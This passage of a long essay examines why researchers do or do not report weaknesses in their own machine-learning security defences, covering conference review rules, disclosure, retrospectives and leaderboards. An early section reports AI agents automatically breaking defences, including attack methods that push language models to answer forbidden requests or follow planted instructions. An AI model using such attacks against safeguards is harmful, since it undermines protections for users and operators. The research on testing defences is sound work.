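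In the March 2025 version, the best agent on real research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and succeeded against 11 of the 51 implementations (21%). It got 31 to run and obtained gradients for 22 of them. It usually failed when a defence masked its gradient, because it didn't recognise or work around the problem. No model succeeded against any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library. On the simplified defences, an agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 75% of the time, so untidy code was protecting many of the real ones.

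The results improved within months. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, also from 2025, Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the real defences, and a combination of agents broke 37%. Both figures come from models that are now old, and newer ones would probably do better.

Newer work has turned to language models. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers let an AI agent repeatedly invent and test attack methods. Its best methods outperformed more than 30 existing ones at making models answer forbidden requests or follow instructions planted by an attacker. They require full access to a model's internals, so not all of them would work directly against a commercial service. The researchers consider their results a lower bound on what such agents can do and a step towards fully automatic testing of new defences. They also found that adjusting the settings of existing attacks often made them much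 stronger, so a defence may have passed its original tests only because nobody tuned the attack.

None of this gives a value for *p*. A success in the benchmark is not always a definitive break, because the researchers may have used a simplified version of a defence or poor settings. Some of the defences had also already been broken in published work, though giving the agent the relevant attack paper didn't help it much. And somebody still has to run the agent on a particular defence and publish what it finds. But money is no longer much of an obstacle, because each attempt in the March 2025 version cost between $0.51 and $3.74 in model fees. Even at the higher price, trying all 51 real implementations would have cost less than $200.

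The designers can use the same tools, which should lower *a*. In the invented example, preparing the report took one of the three months in *a*. If an agent did all of that, *a* would fall to 2 and the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2. But if anyone can break a defence for a few dollars, a paper about one break may no longer impress anyone. If *b* also fell from 1 to 0, the threshold would return to 0.4. The clearest effect of these tools is therefore on *p*, which should rise most for defences with public code that still runs.

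### Students, funders and companies

One failed defence may be a large part of a student's short publication record. The results on less eminent co-authors suggest that students could also get more than their share of the blame if outsiders find an error. But that study measured eminence by publications and citations, so its less eminent authors weren't necessarily students. Fetterman and Sassenberg left open whether a failed replication makes it harder for a junior scientist to get a job. A student may also need the support of a supervisor whose name is on the same paper. In the survey, a third of the scientists who kept quiet were worried about their co-authors' feelings.

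But students have many years ahead of them in which outsiders might find the weakness. They can also sometimes use it in their own work, as Yao did by including both a defence and an attack on it in one dissertation.

There is little evidence on how funders respond. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger describe Charles Glueck, a prominent heart disease researcher whom the US National Institutes of Health censured for serious misconduct in 1987. He kept working as a researcher but never again received money from the agency. Because he was punished for misconduct, his case doesn't show how a funder would treat an honest team whose defence fails. A team halfway through a grant to develop its defence might still fear that reporting a weakness would end the project. A funder could reduce that fear by paying for further attacks on the finished defence as part of the original grant, which would raise *b*.

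A start-up that sells the defence has much more at stake. Suppose it would lose sales equivalent to 8 months of work by reporting the weakness, and the equivalent of 10 months if outsiders discovered it. Suppose also that a follow-up paper is worth nothing to it. The threshold is then 0.8, twice as high as for the academic team, even though discovery would do twice as much damage. The company can also reduce *p* by keeping its code secret.

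Zhang argues that companies often treat their protections as proprietary and have little incentive to describe them in public. He cites a review whose authors knew of no industry defences against several ways of stealing a model. Companies may have no such defences, or they may keep them secret, in which case outsiders can't report their weaknesses.

Wide use of a product can change this, because outsiders have more reason to examine it, which raises *p*, and the company loses more if it is caught. The law may also require the company to report some incidents, even when it would gain by staying silent. But a company that expects to replace the product within a year may still gain by waiting, because its customers bear most of the risk in the meantime. The model leaves out their losses. If the start-up had to compensate customers for 4 months' worth of harm whenever it stayed silent, its threshold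 would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, the same as for the academic team.

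## How reviewers treat a paper that breaks its authors' earlier method

A follow-up paper makes up for some of what researchers lose by reporting a weakness, but only if a conference accepts it. Suppose the team in the invented example writes up its new attack, which reduced robust accuracy from 60% to 10%, and a repair that raises it to 35%. It could submit the paper to a machine learning conference, such as NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, or to a security conference, such as USENIX Security or the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P). At all five, reviewers judge a paper without knowing who wrote it.

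### Authors who write as strangers

Authors keep their names hidden partly by citing their earlier papers as if other people had written them. NeurIPS (2026) tells authors in its handbook to write "In the previous work of Smith et al." instead of "In our previous work". USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) asks them to treat an earlier paper "as though it were written by someone else". The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and ICLR have the same rule for 2027, and ICML had it in 2025. NeurIPS and ICLR reject outright any paper that reveals its authors, and the two security conferences may do so.

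The anonymity rule is meant to stop reviewers from judging a paper by its authors' reputation. When a paper breaks its authors' earlier method, the rule also hides that the method was theirs. The proof-of-learning team still referred to its earlier work as "Jia et al." in the version that carried Jia's name.

Both security conferences let authors black out a reference that they cannot cite in the third person. That doesn't help authors who break their own defence, because they have to name the defence in the paper.

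Anonymity can also keep evidence out of the paper. An unreleased model or notes on failed runs would strengthen the paper, but reviewers would realise that only the defence's designers could have them. The team could write that the designers had supplied the model, which would be true but would suggest that other researchers had broken the defence.

### What reviewers cannot take into account

A team that reports a flaw in its own defence deserves extra trust because the admission goes against its interest, but reviewers can't give that trust if they don't know who wrote the paper. This matters little for the attack itself, because whether the altered images fool the model doesn't depend on who made them.

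Knowing that the authors designed the defence matters more to a reviewer when the paper explains why the defence failed or who deserves credit for noticing. The proof-of-learning team gave its critics too little credit for noticing the problem with the fixed threshold. A reviewer who knew that the designers were assessing their own critics would have had a reason to check that account.

When a defence's designers submit an attack on it, conflict-of-interest rules prevent them and their recent co-authors from reviewing the paper. NeurIPS bars anyone who has written a research article with one of the authors in the last three years, and USENIX has a similar rule. If outsiders submit the attack, the reviewers may include the designers, who know the method better than anyone. For example, Nicolas Papernot and Varun Chandrasekaran, who both helped to design proof-of-learning, appear in the committee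 list for S&P 2027. Either could be assigned to review an outside attack on the protocol, but not another self-report by the same team.

Some conferences can give reviewers part of the missing information. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, authors disclose conflicts of interest to the programme chairs, who may share limited details if reviewers need them to judge the paper. If ICML counted having designed the attacked defence as a conflict, the chairs could tell reviewers that one exists, though even a vague warning would come close to identifying the authors.

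At ICLR, anyone who logs in can comment on a submission while it is under review, and outside commenters have to give their names. If the proof-of-learning paper had been submitted there, the critics could have objected to its account of their work before the conference decided whether to accept it.

After acceptance, the authors' names go on the paper, and they can say in a sentence that they also designed the defence they broke. USENIX asks them to disclose "affiliations, interests, or other facts that might be relevant to readers". Having designed the defence is surely such a fact, but the rule doesn't mention this case, and a team could easily leave its earlier work described in the third person.

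### Objections that the result is narrow or late

The chairs of ICLR describe reviewing as two separate judgements. One is whether the evidence supports the paper's claims, which they call mostly objective. The other is whether the finding is new, unexpected and important, which they call "entirely subjective". Reviewers can accept a team's proof that its old defence fails and still mark the paper down on the second judgement.

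Reviewers could easily object that breaking one little-used method is too narrow. *AutoAdvExBench* observes that academics typically don't count breaking a single defence as a research contribution. In its advice on machine learning submissions, USENIX asks for a threat model that covers how general and practical the attack is. It also rejects machine learning papers without full review if they don't matter to the wider field of systems security. USENIX has stopped taking replication papers for 2027, so it would probably reject a team that had only repeated its old test more carefully, though a new attack might count as original work.

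NeurIPS's written policy is more welcoming. Authors choose one of five contribution types, including "Negative Results", for papers that mainly help readers understand a negative result, and reviewers get separate guidance for each type. But NeurIPS says it expects the bar for these papers to be high, so besides reporting a drop from 60% to 10%, the team would need to show why its first attack failed and preferably whether other defences share the flaw. The proof-of-learning paper did something like this when it separated three assumptions that any similar protocol would need.

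IEEE SaTML, a smaller conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, listed new attacks and new defences among its topics for 2026. A paper on the invented defence would clearly be in scope, but reviewers could find it too narrow.

A conference that accepted the original paper judged its 60% claim important enough to publish, so it seems odd to call the discovery that the claim is false unimportant. But so many defences have failed that another failure may surprise hardly anyone, and if most readers never believed the 60%, the break gives them little new information. The best way to judge whether the objection is fair is to look at who relied on the number. A team that can list twenty later papers that used its defence as a comparison has a much stronger case than one whose defence nobody cited.

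A reviewer may object to the repair for a different reason, feeling that the version with 35% robust accuracy should have been the first paper and that the team now wants credit twice for one piece of work. Anonymous review should prevent this complaint, because the reviewer doesn't know that the same team wrote both papers. The reviewer might instead describe the repair as a small improvement on somebody else's broken method, which could be just as damaging. Some reviewers will also guess the authors' names or come across them online, since all of these conferences except perhaps ICML let authors post the paper online during review.

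Conferences have rules against dividing one piece of work into several papers. NeurIPS treats the authors' other current submissions as prior work, and it may reject two papers if publishing one would leave too little new in the other. This rule could apply to a team that found the weakness before publishing the defence and submitted both papers at the same time, but not to one that found the weakness two years later. Both security conferences also require authors to explain any overlap with their own earlier papers, which the team has to do without revealing that it wrote them.

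The complaint would be reasonable if the team had deliberately held the weakness back. Reviewers usually can't tell, and if they reject every self-report on suspicion, teams will learn to publish new defences without mentioning what was wrong with the old ones. Reviewers would do better to ask whether the team has tested the repair harder than it tested the original.

NeurIPS tells reviewers to cite references when they say a paper isn't novel, because authors can hardly answer a vague complaint. This gives a team that breaks its own earlier method some protection if a reviewer claims the attack is old, but not if the reviewer finds it unimportant, since no reference could settle that.

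Neither objection always leads to rejection, since the proof-of-learning and latent backdoor papers both appeared at conferences. Anyone who wants to know how often reviewers raise these objections could start with ICLR, which also publishes its reviews of rejected papers.

### After a rejection

The consequences of rejection depend on the conference. S&P makes authors wait a year from the original submission before they resubmit the same work, even if they have rewritten the text. A paper that USENIX rejects in its first round for 2027 can't be submitted to the second. When NeurIPS rejects a paper, its authors have two weeks to choose whether to make it public.

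After the decisions, ICLR publishes every submission, including rejected ones, with its authors' names. If the authors withdraw a paper after the deadline, ICLR reveals their names at once and keeps the paper online. A team that submits a paper breaking its own earlier method there will therefore have it made public, whatever the reviewers think. At the other conferences, such a paper could stay unpublished if it is rejected. But authors can post a preprint during review, so a team that wants to tell readers about the weakness doesn't have to wait for reviewers' approval.

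### What happens to authors who admit weaknesses

Every NeurIPS submission must include a checklist that states, among other things, whether the paper discusses its limitations. In its guidance for that item, NeurIPS (2026) acknowledges that authors may fear rejection if they are completely honest, but warns that it would be worse if reviewers found a limitation the paper had left out. It promises to instruct reviewers "to not penalize honesty concerning limitations", and in its handbook it tells them that they should generally reward such honesty.

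In the team's self-report, this promise protects admissions about the new attack and the repair, such as having tested the repair only on small images. It doesn't cover the old paper, which is no longer under review. The promise would have helped the team more two years earlier, if they had already suspected that a stronger attack might work. The proof-of-learning designers included a warning of that kind in their first paper.

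The security conferences rely less on authors to volunteer weaknesses. S&P publishes an assessment of under 500 words with every accepted paper, listing why the committee accepted it and what concerns remain. Authors can publish a reply of the same length, and a concern is removed from the assessment if they address it in the final version. USENIX can make acceptance depend on changes, which may include an explicit discussion of limitations. In both cases, readers of the final paper may learn about a weakness that the authors would have preferred not to mention.

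Researchers don't necessarily believe that it is safe to be honest about limitations. In *REAL ML*, Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) developed exercises to help machine learning researchers write about limitations. While developing them, they interviewed 20 machine learning researchers and six experts from neighbouring fields, then surveyed four more researchers who had tried the exercises on unpublished papers.

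More than half of the participants mentioned the fear that disclosing limitations would make rejection more likely. One said that papers could be rejected for mentioning too few limitations or too many, and reported withholding some to avoid giving reviewers "fuel". Another usually listed only three or four per paper. Two junior researchers said their advisers had told them they had listed too many. A participant who worked on adversarial attacks had left out limitations that mattered to society because other papers didn't mention them.

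Smith and colleagues also write that discussion of limitations "remains uncommon" in machine learning, but they state this as background and did not count papers. They recruited most participants on Twitter, and people who volunteer for a study of limitations may care about them more than most researchers do. If so, other researchers may disclose even less. The study is from 2022, a year after NeurIPS introduced its checklist, so habits may have changed since.

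This fear applies especially to defence papers, because their most important limitation is usually the threat model. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) complained that authors could apparently get a defence accepted only by claiming that it worked under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy. He knew of good papers with narrower claims that conferences kept rejecting. This was one expert's impression, from before the checklist existed. But if reviewers do prefer sweeping claims, they encourage teams to make the kind of claim that somebody will later have to withdraw. A team that had claimed 60% accuracy only against attackers without access to the model's parameters might have had nothing to correct.

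### Ethics rules and the people affected

S&P has the most specific rule for cases where companies have already built the old defence into their products. When research uncovers a vulnerability in a system that people are using, authors must tell the makers of the affected systems by the deadline for replying to reviews. If they can't, they must contact the chairs, who allow longer delays only in exceptional cases. Reviewers may treat missing disclosure as a reason to reject the paper.

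The team would therefore have to write to all three companies within the review period. If nobody had deployed the defence, the team would have nobody to notify, but it would still have to fill in a field on ethics and discuss how others could misuse its new attack.

NeurIPS asks authors who expose a security vulnerability to follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owners. A team that reports a weakness in its own prototype would be following its own procedures, so the rule only has force when someone else runs the defence. If reviewers flag a paper, NeurIPS sends it to ethics reviewers, who can't reject it, although the programme chairs can in extreme cases.

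ICLR recommends, but does not require, an ethics statement of up to a page when a paper raises concerns such as "potentially harmful insights" or security issues. USENIX required an appendix on ethics for its 2026 conference and could reject a paper without one. For 2027 it only strongly encourages the appendix, on the grounds that familiar kinds of research should need little ethical analysis. Its reviewers still assess the ethics of every paper and can ask for more information.

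USENIX has the strictest rules on code. Every paper needs an appendix that describes its code, data and models and how to obtain them, and USENIX accepts a paper only if its authors release everything that can be public. They may withhold material because of "adversarial risk", but USENIX asks them to show it to reviewers if at all possible. The team could therefore let reviewers run the attack without releasing it publicly.

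S&P strongly encourages authors to share their code. NeurIPS encourages it too, but won't reject a paper just because the code is missing, unless the code is central to the contribution. Authors must still offer some reasonable way to reproduce the results.

Anonymity can conflict with disclosure. The team can write privately to three known companies, since S&P and USENIX both allow it. But it also needs a public warning for users it doesn't know about, and that is harder to combine with anonymity. S&P asks authors not to advertise their results widely during review, but they can ask the chairs for an exception. NeurIPS may treat aggressive advertising as a breach of its rules. A note on the project's own page seems unlikely to count as aggressive advertising, though any reviewer who saw it would learn who had found the flaw. USENIX expressly lets authors disclose vulnerabilities to the public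 during review, as long as they don't seem to be timing the publicity to reveal themselves to reviewers.

These requirements apply only to the paper under review, so they don't oblige a team to retest a defence it published earlier or to report a weakness it already knows about. If the team moved on to an unrelated subject and never mentioned the old defence again, it could meet every requirement without correcting the 60% figure. The team comes closest to having a duty when it submits a new defence and compares it with the old one, because printing 60% in the comparison table while knowing that the true figure is at most 10% would mislead reviewers about the result they have to judge.

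### How well reviewers spot a weak evaluation

Reviewers accepted the original 60% figure, so the team may reasonably wonder how carefully reviewers will check the correction. Two cases from before 2025 show how much reviewers could miss.

AmI was designed to detect altered pictures in face recognition. Its designers found the neurons that seemed most important and made a second version of the network in which those neurons had more influence. AmI rejected any picture on which the two networks disagreed. NeurIPS made the AmI paper a spotlight in 2018, a distinction for the top 3% of submissions.

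The abstract of Carlini's *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* reads, in full, "No." Carlini first ignored the defence and altered a picture until the undefended network confidently gave a wrong answer he had chosen at random. He then checked whether the defended system made the same mistake, and started again if it didn't. This always worked eventually, with a median of 25 attempts. AmI detected none of the resulting pictures, although it wrongly rejected 9.9% of unaltered ones.

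The 25 attempts suggest how a weak test could have made AmI look good. If every attempt had the same chance *c* of success, a median of 25 would mean

1 − (1 − *c*)<sup>25</sup> ≈ 0.5

which gives a *c* of about 2.7%. Someone who attacked each picture only once would then have concluded that AmI stopped 97% of attacks.

Reviewers could not have known that the defence could be broken without running an attack, but they could have noticed that the paper had no threat model. It omitted the limit on each pixel's change, which the designers gave elsewhere as 0.01, about a third of the usual limit. Strictly speaking, Carlini therefore had no precise claim to break. USENIX's current rules for machine learning papers would at least require the authors to state a threat model.

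DEEPSEC, which S&P accepted in the same period, was a software platform for comparing many attacks and defences. Flaws in it could affect more people than a flaw in one defence, because researchers might use its rankings to choose their tests. Carlini wrote in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform* that even the platform's simplest attack was faulty. The DEEPSEC paper reported that the fast gradient sign method fooled an undefended model on 30.4% of handwritten digits. When Carlini ran the released code he got 38.3%, and with another library's version of the attack he got 61%. He then tested DEEPSEC's own model on the altered pictures from the other library, and it also got 61% of them wrong.

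He also objected to how the platform measured security. Its creators tested the defended models on pictures altered using an undefended one, when they should have attacked each defence directly. They then averaged the results over many attacks. Suppose nine weak attacks leave a defence 90% accurate and a tenth attack reduces its accuracy to zero. The average is 81%, but a real attacker will use the tenth attack. In one experiment, they allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.6, more than enough to turn any picture grey.

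Carlini wrote that DEEPSEC's acceptance "seriously calls into question" the symposium's ability to judge this kind of research. His critique is an unfinished draft and gives only one side of the dispute, so it isn't enough to judge DEEPSEC as a whole. The result with the saved pictures is the strongest part of the critique, because it doesn't depend on whose attack code was right.

In 2024 the same symposium published Sabre, and the grey square also rules out Sabre's reported accuracy. Carlini went looking for papers that seemed wrong, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often reviewers make such mistakes. But they show that a paper with an unsound evaluation can get into a selective conference and even win a prize given to the best few per cent.

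In his 2020 post, Carlini blamed this partly on a shortage of suitable reviewers. He put the number of defences against altered images submitted to each recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS at between 50 and 100. If a conference receives *N* such papers, gives each one *n* reviewers at random, and a share *q* of those reviewers can judge an attack properly, the expected number of papers that no expert sees is

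N × (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

If half of reviewers were experts and each of 75 papers were assigned three reviewers at random, about nine papers would get no expert. If only a quarter were experts, about 32 would get none. Conferences try to match reviewers to papers, which should lower these numbers.

More recent evidence is about the supply of reviewers, not their accuracy. The ICLR chairs write in their post on the 2027 rules that a fast-growing field may not have enough experts to examine everything people want to publish, and that AI tools have made it much easier to produce something that looks like a paper. At ICLR 2026, about a fifth of submissions had no author on the reviewing committee. The chairs now limit how many papers people can submit, partly to protect reviewers' time.

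When experts are scarce, a self-report may go to a reviewer who can't tell that the old evaluation was weak. That reviewer may not see why the new attack matters, and may also accept the repair too easily. The 35% reported for the repaired defence is an upper bound, just as the 60% was. Under anonymous review, the reviewer also doesn't know that the figure comes from people who have already overestimated this defence once.

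The team can make the first part of its claim easy to check by submitting the altered pictures. A thousand colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels take up about 3 megabytes. NeurIPS accepts supplementary files of up to 100 megabytes, though its reviewers don't have to open them.

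## What happens to the record after acceptance

If a conference accepts the team's new paper, the old one will remain in print. The new paper names the old defence and gives its robust accuracy as 10%, but someone who opens the old paper will still read that it is 60%. Whether that reader learns about the lower figure depends on what the authors and the conference can do to a paper that is already published.

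### What the authors can change

The preprint is the easiest copy to correct. arXiv, a server where machine learning researchers post preprints, lets authors add new versions, so the team could put the new figure in the abstract. But Sodhani, Jaiswal and colleagues observe in *Ideas for Improving the Field of Machine Learning*, a report on a 2019 workshop, that researchers often update a paper to add results but rarely to share a changed opinion of it. The online abstract of the adversarial logit pairing paper, for example, still gives its original 27.9%. The workshop's panel suggested letting people cite each version separately, so that authors could get credit for a correction.

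A new preprint version doesn't change the copy in the proceedings. Readers who go straight to the conference's website, or who saved the earlier version, will miss the revision.

Comments on OpenReview, the website ICLR uses for reviewing, are easier to find because they appear on the paper's own page. But Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a proposal for a new conference track, that few people notice these comments and that they carry little weight because no independent expert has checked them. They give their side of a dispute over an ICLR 2025 submission that Rylan Schaeffer had publicly criticised. The area chair, who oversees the reviewers, rejected the paper but was overruled, and it became a spotlight. ICLR invites comments while a paper is under review, so a team that finds its mistake two years later would need to check whether the page still accepts them.

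A note in the code reaches people who install the defence, even if they never read the paper. The team can also make the program print a warning whenever it starts, which is harder to overlook than a line in the documentation. The note should name the version it refers to, since code can change, as Sabre's did, while the paper stays the same.

The authors could also ask the conference to withdraw the paper or attach a correction. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest machine learning conferences in mid-2025 generally had no procedure for attaching a correction, no editorial board with the power to remove a flawed paper, and no way to make authors withdraw one. They also report that authors hardly ever withdrew papers voluntarily, even after admitting a mistake. Journals can print corrections and force retractions. Schaeffer and colleagues are campaigning for change, and conferences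 revise their rules often, so a team would do well to ask the chairs what they will do now.

Researchers who report a flaw in their own paper are willing to withdraw it, so it matters little that nobody can force them to. However, they have no official place to put a notice. Withdrawal may also be the wrong remedy. If the paper disappears, readers of later work that compares itself with the 60% figure can no longer look up how the team measured it. A notice on the first page would correct the claim and leave the evidence in place.

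A new paper can explain the failure fully, and reviewers will have examined it, but readers have to find it. Finding an explanation can be hard even when an author has spoken out. The 2014 paper on Doc2Vec, a method for turning documents into lists of numbers, has almost 14,000 citations. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the second of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible, but readers have to piece together the whole story from comments scattered across the internet.

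A reader who opens only the proceedings copy will learn about the problem only if the conference attaches a notice or withdraws the paper. Any other measure depends on the reader looking elsewhere.

### The ML Retrospectives experiment

In 2019 a group of researchers tried to make it normal for authors to criticise their own papers. The idea came from Ryan Lowe, then a doctoral student, who explained it in The Gradient's *Introducing Retrospectives*. Two years earlier he had helped to write a prize-winning paper on ADEM, a neural network that scores the replies of dialogue systems. The paper discussed ADEM's tendency to give short replies higher scores. But Lowe had also tried ADEM on another project's data, where it did badly. He attributed this to differences in how the two projects had collected their data and left the result out of the paper.

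After publication, other researchers told Lowe that ADEM didn't work well on their data, and a student emailed him some simple checks that it failed. He began telling people in conversation that he wouldn't use ADEM to evaluate dialogue systems yet. But he hesitated to update the preprint because he didn't want to spend time on rigorous new tests, and a spreadsheet from a student he didn't know seemed too informal to include.

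Lowe used the term "paper debt" for the gap between what authors know about their paper and what readers can learn from it. People who meet the authors at conferences can ask them directly, so the gap is widest for those who can't afford to attend.

The project's website hosted short documents called retrospectives. NeurIPS's *Retrospectives*, the announcement of the first workshop, put the purpose as a question: "What should readers of this paper know now" that they can't find in the original? The answer could be a flaw in the method, a limit on where it works or a change of mind.

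ML Retrospectives accepted a retrospective only from an author of the original paper. According to its instructions, a retrospective could be any length and might take as little as 20 minutes to write. The organisers checked that the writer was an author, that the text was relevant and that it followed a code of conduct, but they did not send it to reviewers. They strongly recommended telling co-authors about the retrospective and linking to it in a footnote on the first page of the preprint. If the flaw was serious, they also recommended correcting the paper itself.

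Authors who wanted a publication could submit their retrospectives to the ML Retrospectives workshops at NeurIPS 2019 and ICML 2020. The 2019 selection criteria included "vulnerability and honesty", clear writing and useful new insights. The organisers considered the original paper's influence but also encouraged retrospectives on papers with few citations. A team whose defence had received little attention could therefore submit a correction that an ordinary conference might consider too narrow.

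### Whether a new venue changed the incentives

Sodhani and colleagues, five of whom had helped to organise the 2019 workshop, thought authors might be more open about limitations after acceptance, because admitting one could no longer get the paper rejected. But writing about limitations still took time, and few formal venues accepted this kind of work. Participants also worried that publishing a mistake could hurt a junior researcher's career. They suggested that senior researchers should do it first, or that conferences should ask winners of best paper awards, whose reputations were already secure.

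A report on retrospectives expressed doubts about making them compulsory, because authors might do the minimum and resent it. Conferences could instead ask a random sample of authors to write one, though the report warns that organisers might misuse this power. The report doesn't mention that random requests would also help authors whose defence has a hidden weakness, because answering wouldn't suggest that they had something to confess.

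The invented figures in the discussion of incentives suggest how much an informal venue could help. There, the team gained from reporting only if the chance of discovery was above 40%. Suppose a retrospective takes almost no time to prepare, which leaves the 2 months of damage to the team's reputation, but a workshop publication is worth only a quarter of a month. If being found out by others still costs 5 months, the threshold becomes

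(2 − 0.25) / 5 = 35%

Making the report quick to write helps researchers a little, but the main deterrent is the risk to their reputations, which a website can't remove unless opinions also change. In ML Retrospectives' *FAQ*, the organisers responded to the objection that researchers are too self-interested by saying that they weren't sure the project would work either.

### How many retrospectives there were, and what followed

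The programme in NeurIPS's *Retrospectives lightning talks* (2019) lists six short talks about earlier papers. ML Retrospectives' call for the second workshop, *Retrospectives @ICML 2020* (2020), lists four publications from the first, including one on deep reinforcement learning that is not among the six talks. The first workshop therefore produced at least seven retrospectives. Psychology's Loss-of-Confidence Project, which the organisers knew about, received thirteen statements. The plan for ICML was also modest, since ICML's *MLRetrospectives* described an opportunity for "a few retrospectives".

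To judge by their titles, none of the seven retrospectives was about a security defence, and some were not admissions of failure. In *A Retrospective for "Lessons Learned from The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis"*, Frankle looks back on his first machine learning publication, which showed that small vision networks contain much smaller networks that can learn just as well. He wrote down what he had learned while turning an idea into a finished paper, hoping to help others. Such lessons are useful, but they are easier to publish than an admission that one's own result was wrong. The project therefore attracted fewer corrections than retrospectives.

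ML Retrospectives' *ML-RSA @NeurIPS 2020* (2020) announced that the third workshop would shift its main focus to surveys and analyses of whole fields, though the organisers would still accept retrospectives. They also required anonymous submissions, which is awkward for a retrospective because its point is that the original author wrote it. The programme by Yadav, Pradhan and colleagues (2020), in *ML Retrospectives, Surveys & Meta-Analyses (ML-RSA)*, lists 22 posters, none with "retrospective" in its title. It doesn't mark each paper's type, so a few may have been retrospectives.

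In September 2025 the ML Retrospectives front page still invited submissions to the 2020 workshop. The idea had spread a little, to a 2021 workshop at MLSys, a conference on machine learning and computer systems. That workshop, called MLSys' *Journal of Opportunities, Unexpected limitations, Retrospectives, Negative results, and Experiences*, asked for negative results, retrospectives and accounts of failed projects.

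The numbers may be small because researchers had little to gain, had not heard of the project, or preferred to put corrections elsewhere. The organisers did not run a comparison that could separate these explanations. Still, a friendly venue and a very short form were not enough to make self-criticism routine.

### The proposal for a "Refutations and Critiques" track

Schaeffer and colleagues want NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to create a track for papers that challenge earlier research. Two of these researchers, Jessica Forde and Jesse Dodge, helped to organise the 2020 retrospectives workshop. The proposed track is much broader than the workshop, because people could challenge others' papers as well as their own, and reviewers would examine every submission.

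Reviewers accept flawed papers, and conferences sometimes give them prizes. "Privacy for Free", for example, which won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML in 2022, claimed that data condensation could be used to train models that were both accurate and private. Carlini and two colleagues replied that the method gave no more privacy than a naive alternative and that a widely used standard method did better. They also objected that one assumption in a proof was stronger than the result it was supposed to establish. Their reply appeared as a preprint, without the peer review that the original paper had passed.

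Schaeffer and colleagues think reforming peer review is an impractical way to keep flawed papers from being accepted. NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, and its reviewers are unpaid and have only a few weeks, whereas a critic can spend months on one paper. Without a conference track for critiques, some critics say nothing. One researcher who found that a new training method had been compared with a badly tuned rival reported this only on Twitter, because he thought the field wouldn't value a paper about it. On social media, a person's following can count for more than the evidence, and authors can dismiss a valid criticism because nobody has reviewed it.

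The track is called "Refutations and Critiques" because a result can be reproducible and still mislead. This is true of the invented defence, since anyone who reran the team's old attack would seem to confirm the 60% figure.

Reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous, constructive and about a central claim, and how much it matters. The conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it criticises, much as a journal links a correction. This link would probably be the most useful part of the proposal for readers of an old defence paper, because follow-up papers currently have no such link.

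Criticised authors would have a formal role. Reviewers could check that these authors know about the objections and have had a chance to reply, and the authors might take part in several rounds of discussion. The ensemble defence shows why this is useful. Fort, one of its designers, found the error in its critics' experiments, but Schaeffer and colleagues write that the critics discovered it themselves. Fort could have corrected this account if he had reviewed it.

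When authors criticise their own work, however, this safeguard disappears, because they are also the ones being criticised. Someone else would have to test their account of what went wrong. In the proof-of-learning case, the conference could have asked the outside team at Zhejiang University to respond. Original co-authors who disagree with the correction could also reply.

The proposal may also help researchers who report flaws in their own defences. It acknowledges that anonymous review may be unrealistic for critiques, for example when the evidence includes a public exchange about the code. Without anonymity, a team could say openly that it designed the defence and include evidence that would otherwise have identified the team.

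### Doubts about the track

The first of three objections Schaeffer and colleagues discuss is that existing tracks already publish important criticism. They concede that this happens, and that one such paper, which questioned years of apparent progress in reinforcement learning, won an award. But they argue that critiques have a harder time with reviewers who don't care about the earlier work or are connected with it. They acknowledge that their evidence is mostly anecdotal. Of the five controversies they describe at greatest length, three involve critiques by members of their own group. Those members have experience of publishing criticism, but they are also likely to remember the cases in which reviewers treated them badly.

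The second objection is that the track might attract petty or hostile papers. The rule against trivial complaints should help, and the authors' right of reply might discourage personal attacks. The third is that critiques can be wrong. A mistaken refutation in an official track and permanently linked to the original could do more damage than a mistaken blog post, so reviewers would have to check critiques especially carefully.

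The proposed track for critiques would draw on the same overworked reviewers whose mistakes it is meant to correct, and the proposal does not fully solve this problem. Checking a critique should be easier than discovering the flaw, particularly if the critics supply altered images that anyone can run through the model. A critique without such evidence might take as much expertise to review as the original paper did.

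The standard for importance would also make it harder for teams to correct themselves. Reviewers would judge a critique partly by how influential the original paper was, so a team's critique of its own little-known defence would probably be rejected. There are good reasons to reserve scarce reviewing time for famous papers. But somebody may still install the little-known defence, and its readers would need a simpler form of correction that doesn't have to compete for a place.

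Participants in the 2019 workshop had also warned that a recurring workshop with its own proceedings could create "an unhealthy two-tier system". The 2025 proposal is meant to avoid this by placing critiques at the main conferences, with equal prestige. It cites the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track, which the conference created because authors had too little incentive to publish such work in the main track. However, a new track would not automatically have equal prestige, and the proposal's authors suggest a trial first.

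The "Negative Results" category in NeurIPS's 2026 rules may lead reviewers to judge a paper on a failed defence more fairly. But it doesn't by itself add a notice to the paper that proposed the defence, or give the criticised authors a part in the review.

### Leaderboards and reproducibility venues

The maintainers of a public leaderboard can sometimes correct a result that remains unchanged in the proceedings. RobustBench, for example, ranks defended image classifiers by robust accuracy under a common set of attacks. On such a leaderboard, the maintainers can change an entry from 60% to 10% as soon as they confirm a better attack. Researchers choosing a defence to compare with their own are likely to look there, so the correction reaches some of the people who need it most.

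If the maintainers delete the entry, people may assume that nobody ever tested the defence. If they overwrite the number, readers of older papers won't understand where the 60% in those papers came from. An entry that shows both figures, with dates and a link to the stronger attack, would avoid both problems. It should also say whether the new attack was designed for that defence. Otherwise a defence that many people have tried to break may rank below a weaker one that has faced only the standard attacks.

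Leaderboards also cover only defences that somebody has submitted, and only under the threat model the maintainers chose. They have no obvious place for a corrected explanation, such as Redwood's admission that its tone had been too positive.

Reproducibility venues offer more checking. ICLR hosted a reproducibility challenge in 2018 that later grew into its own conference. TMLR, a machine learning journal, invites reproducibility studies and gives successful ones a certificate. Even there, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, one author argued forcefully to reviewers that his study mattered before they accepted it. These venues suit a team whose original result came from a bug, because rerunning the experiment correctly will expose the bug. A team that has found a stronger attack on its defence needs reviewers who understand that the old result can be reproducible and still fail to support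 the paper's claim.

### Visibility, checking and permanence

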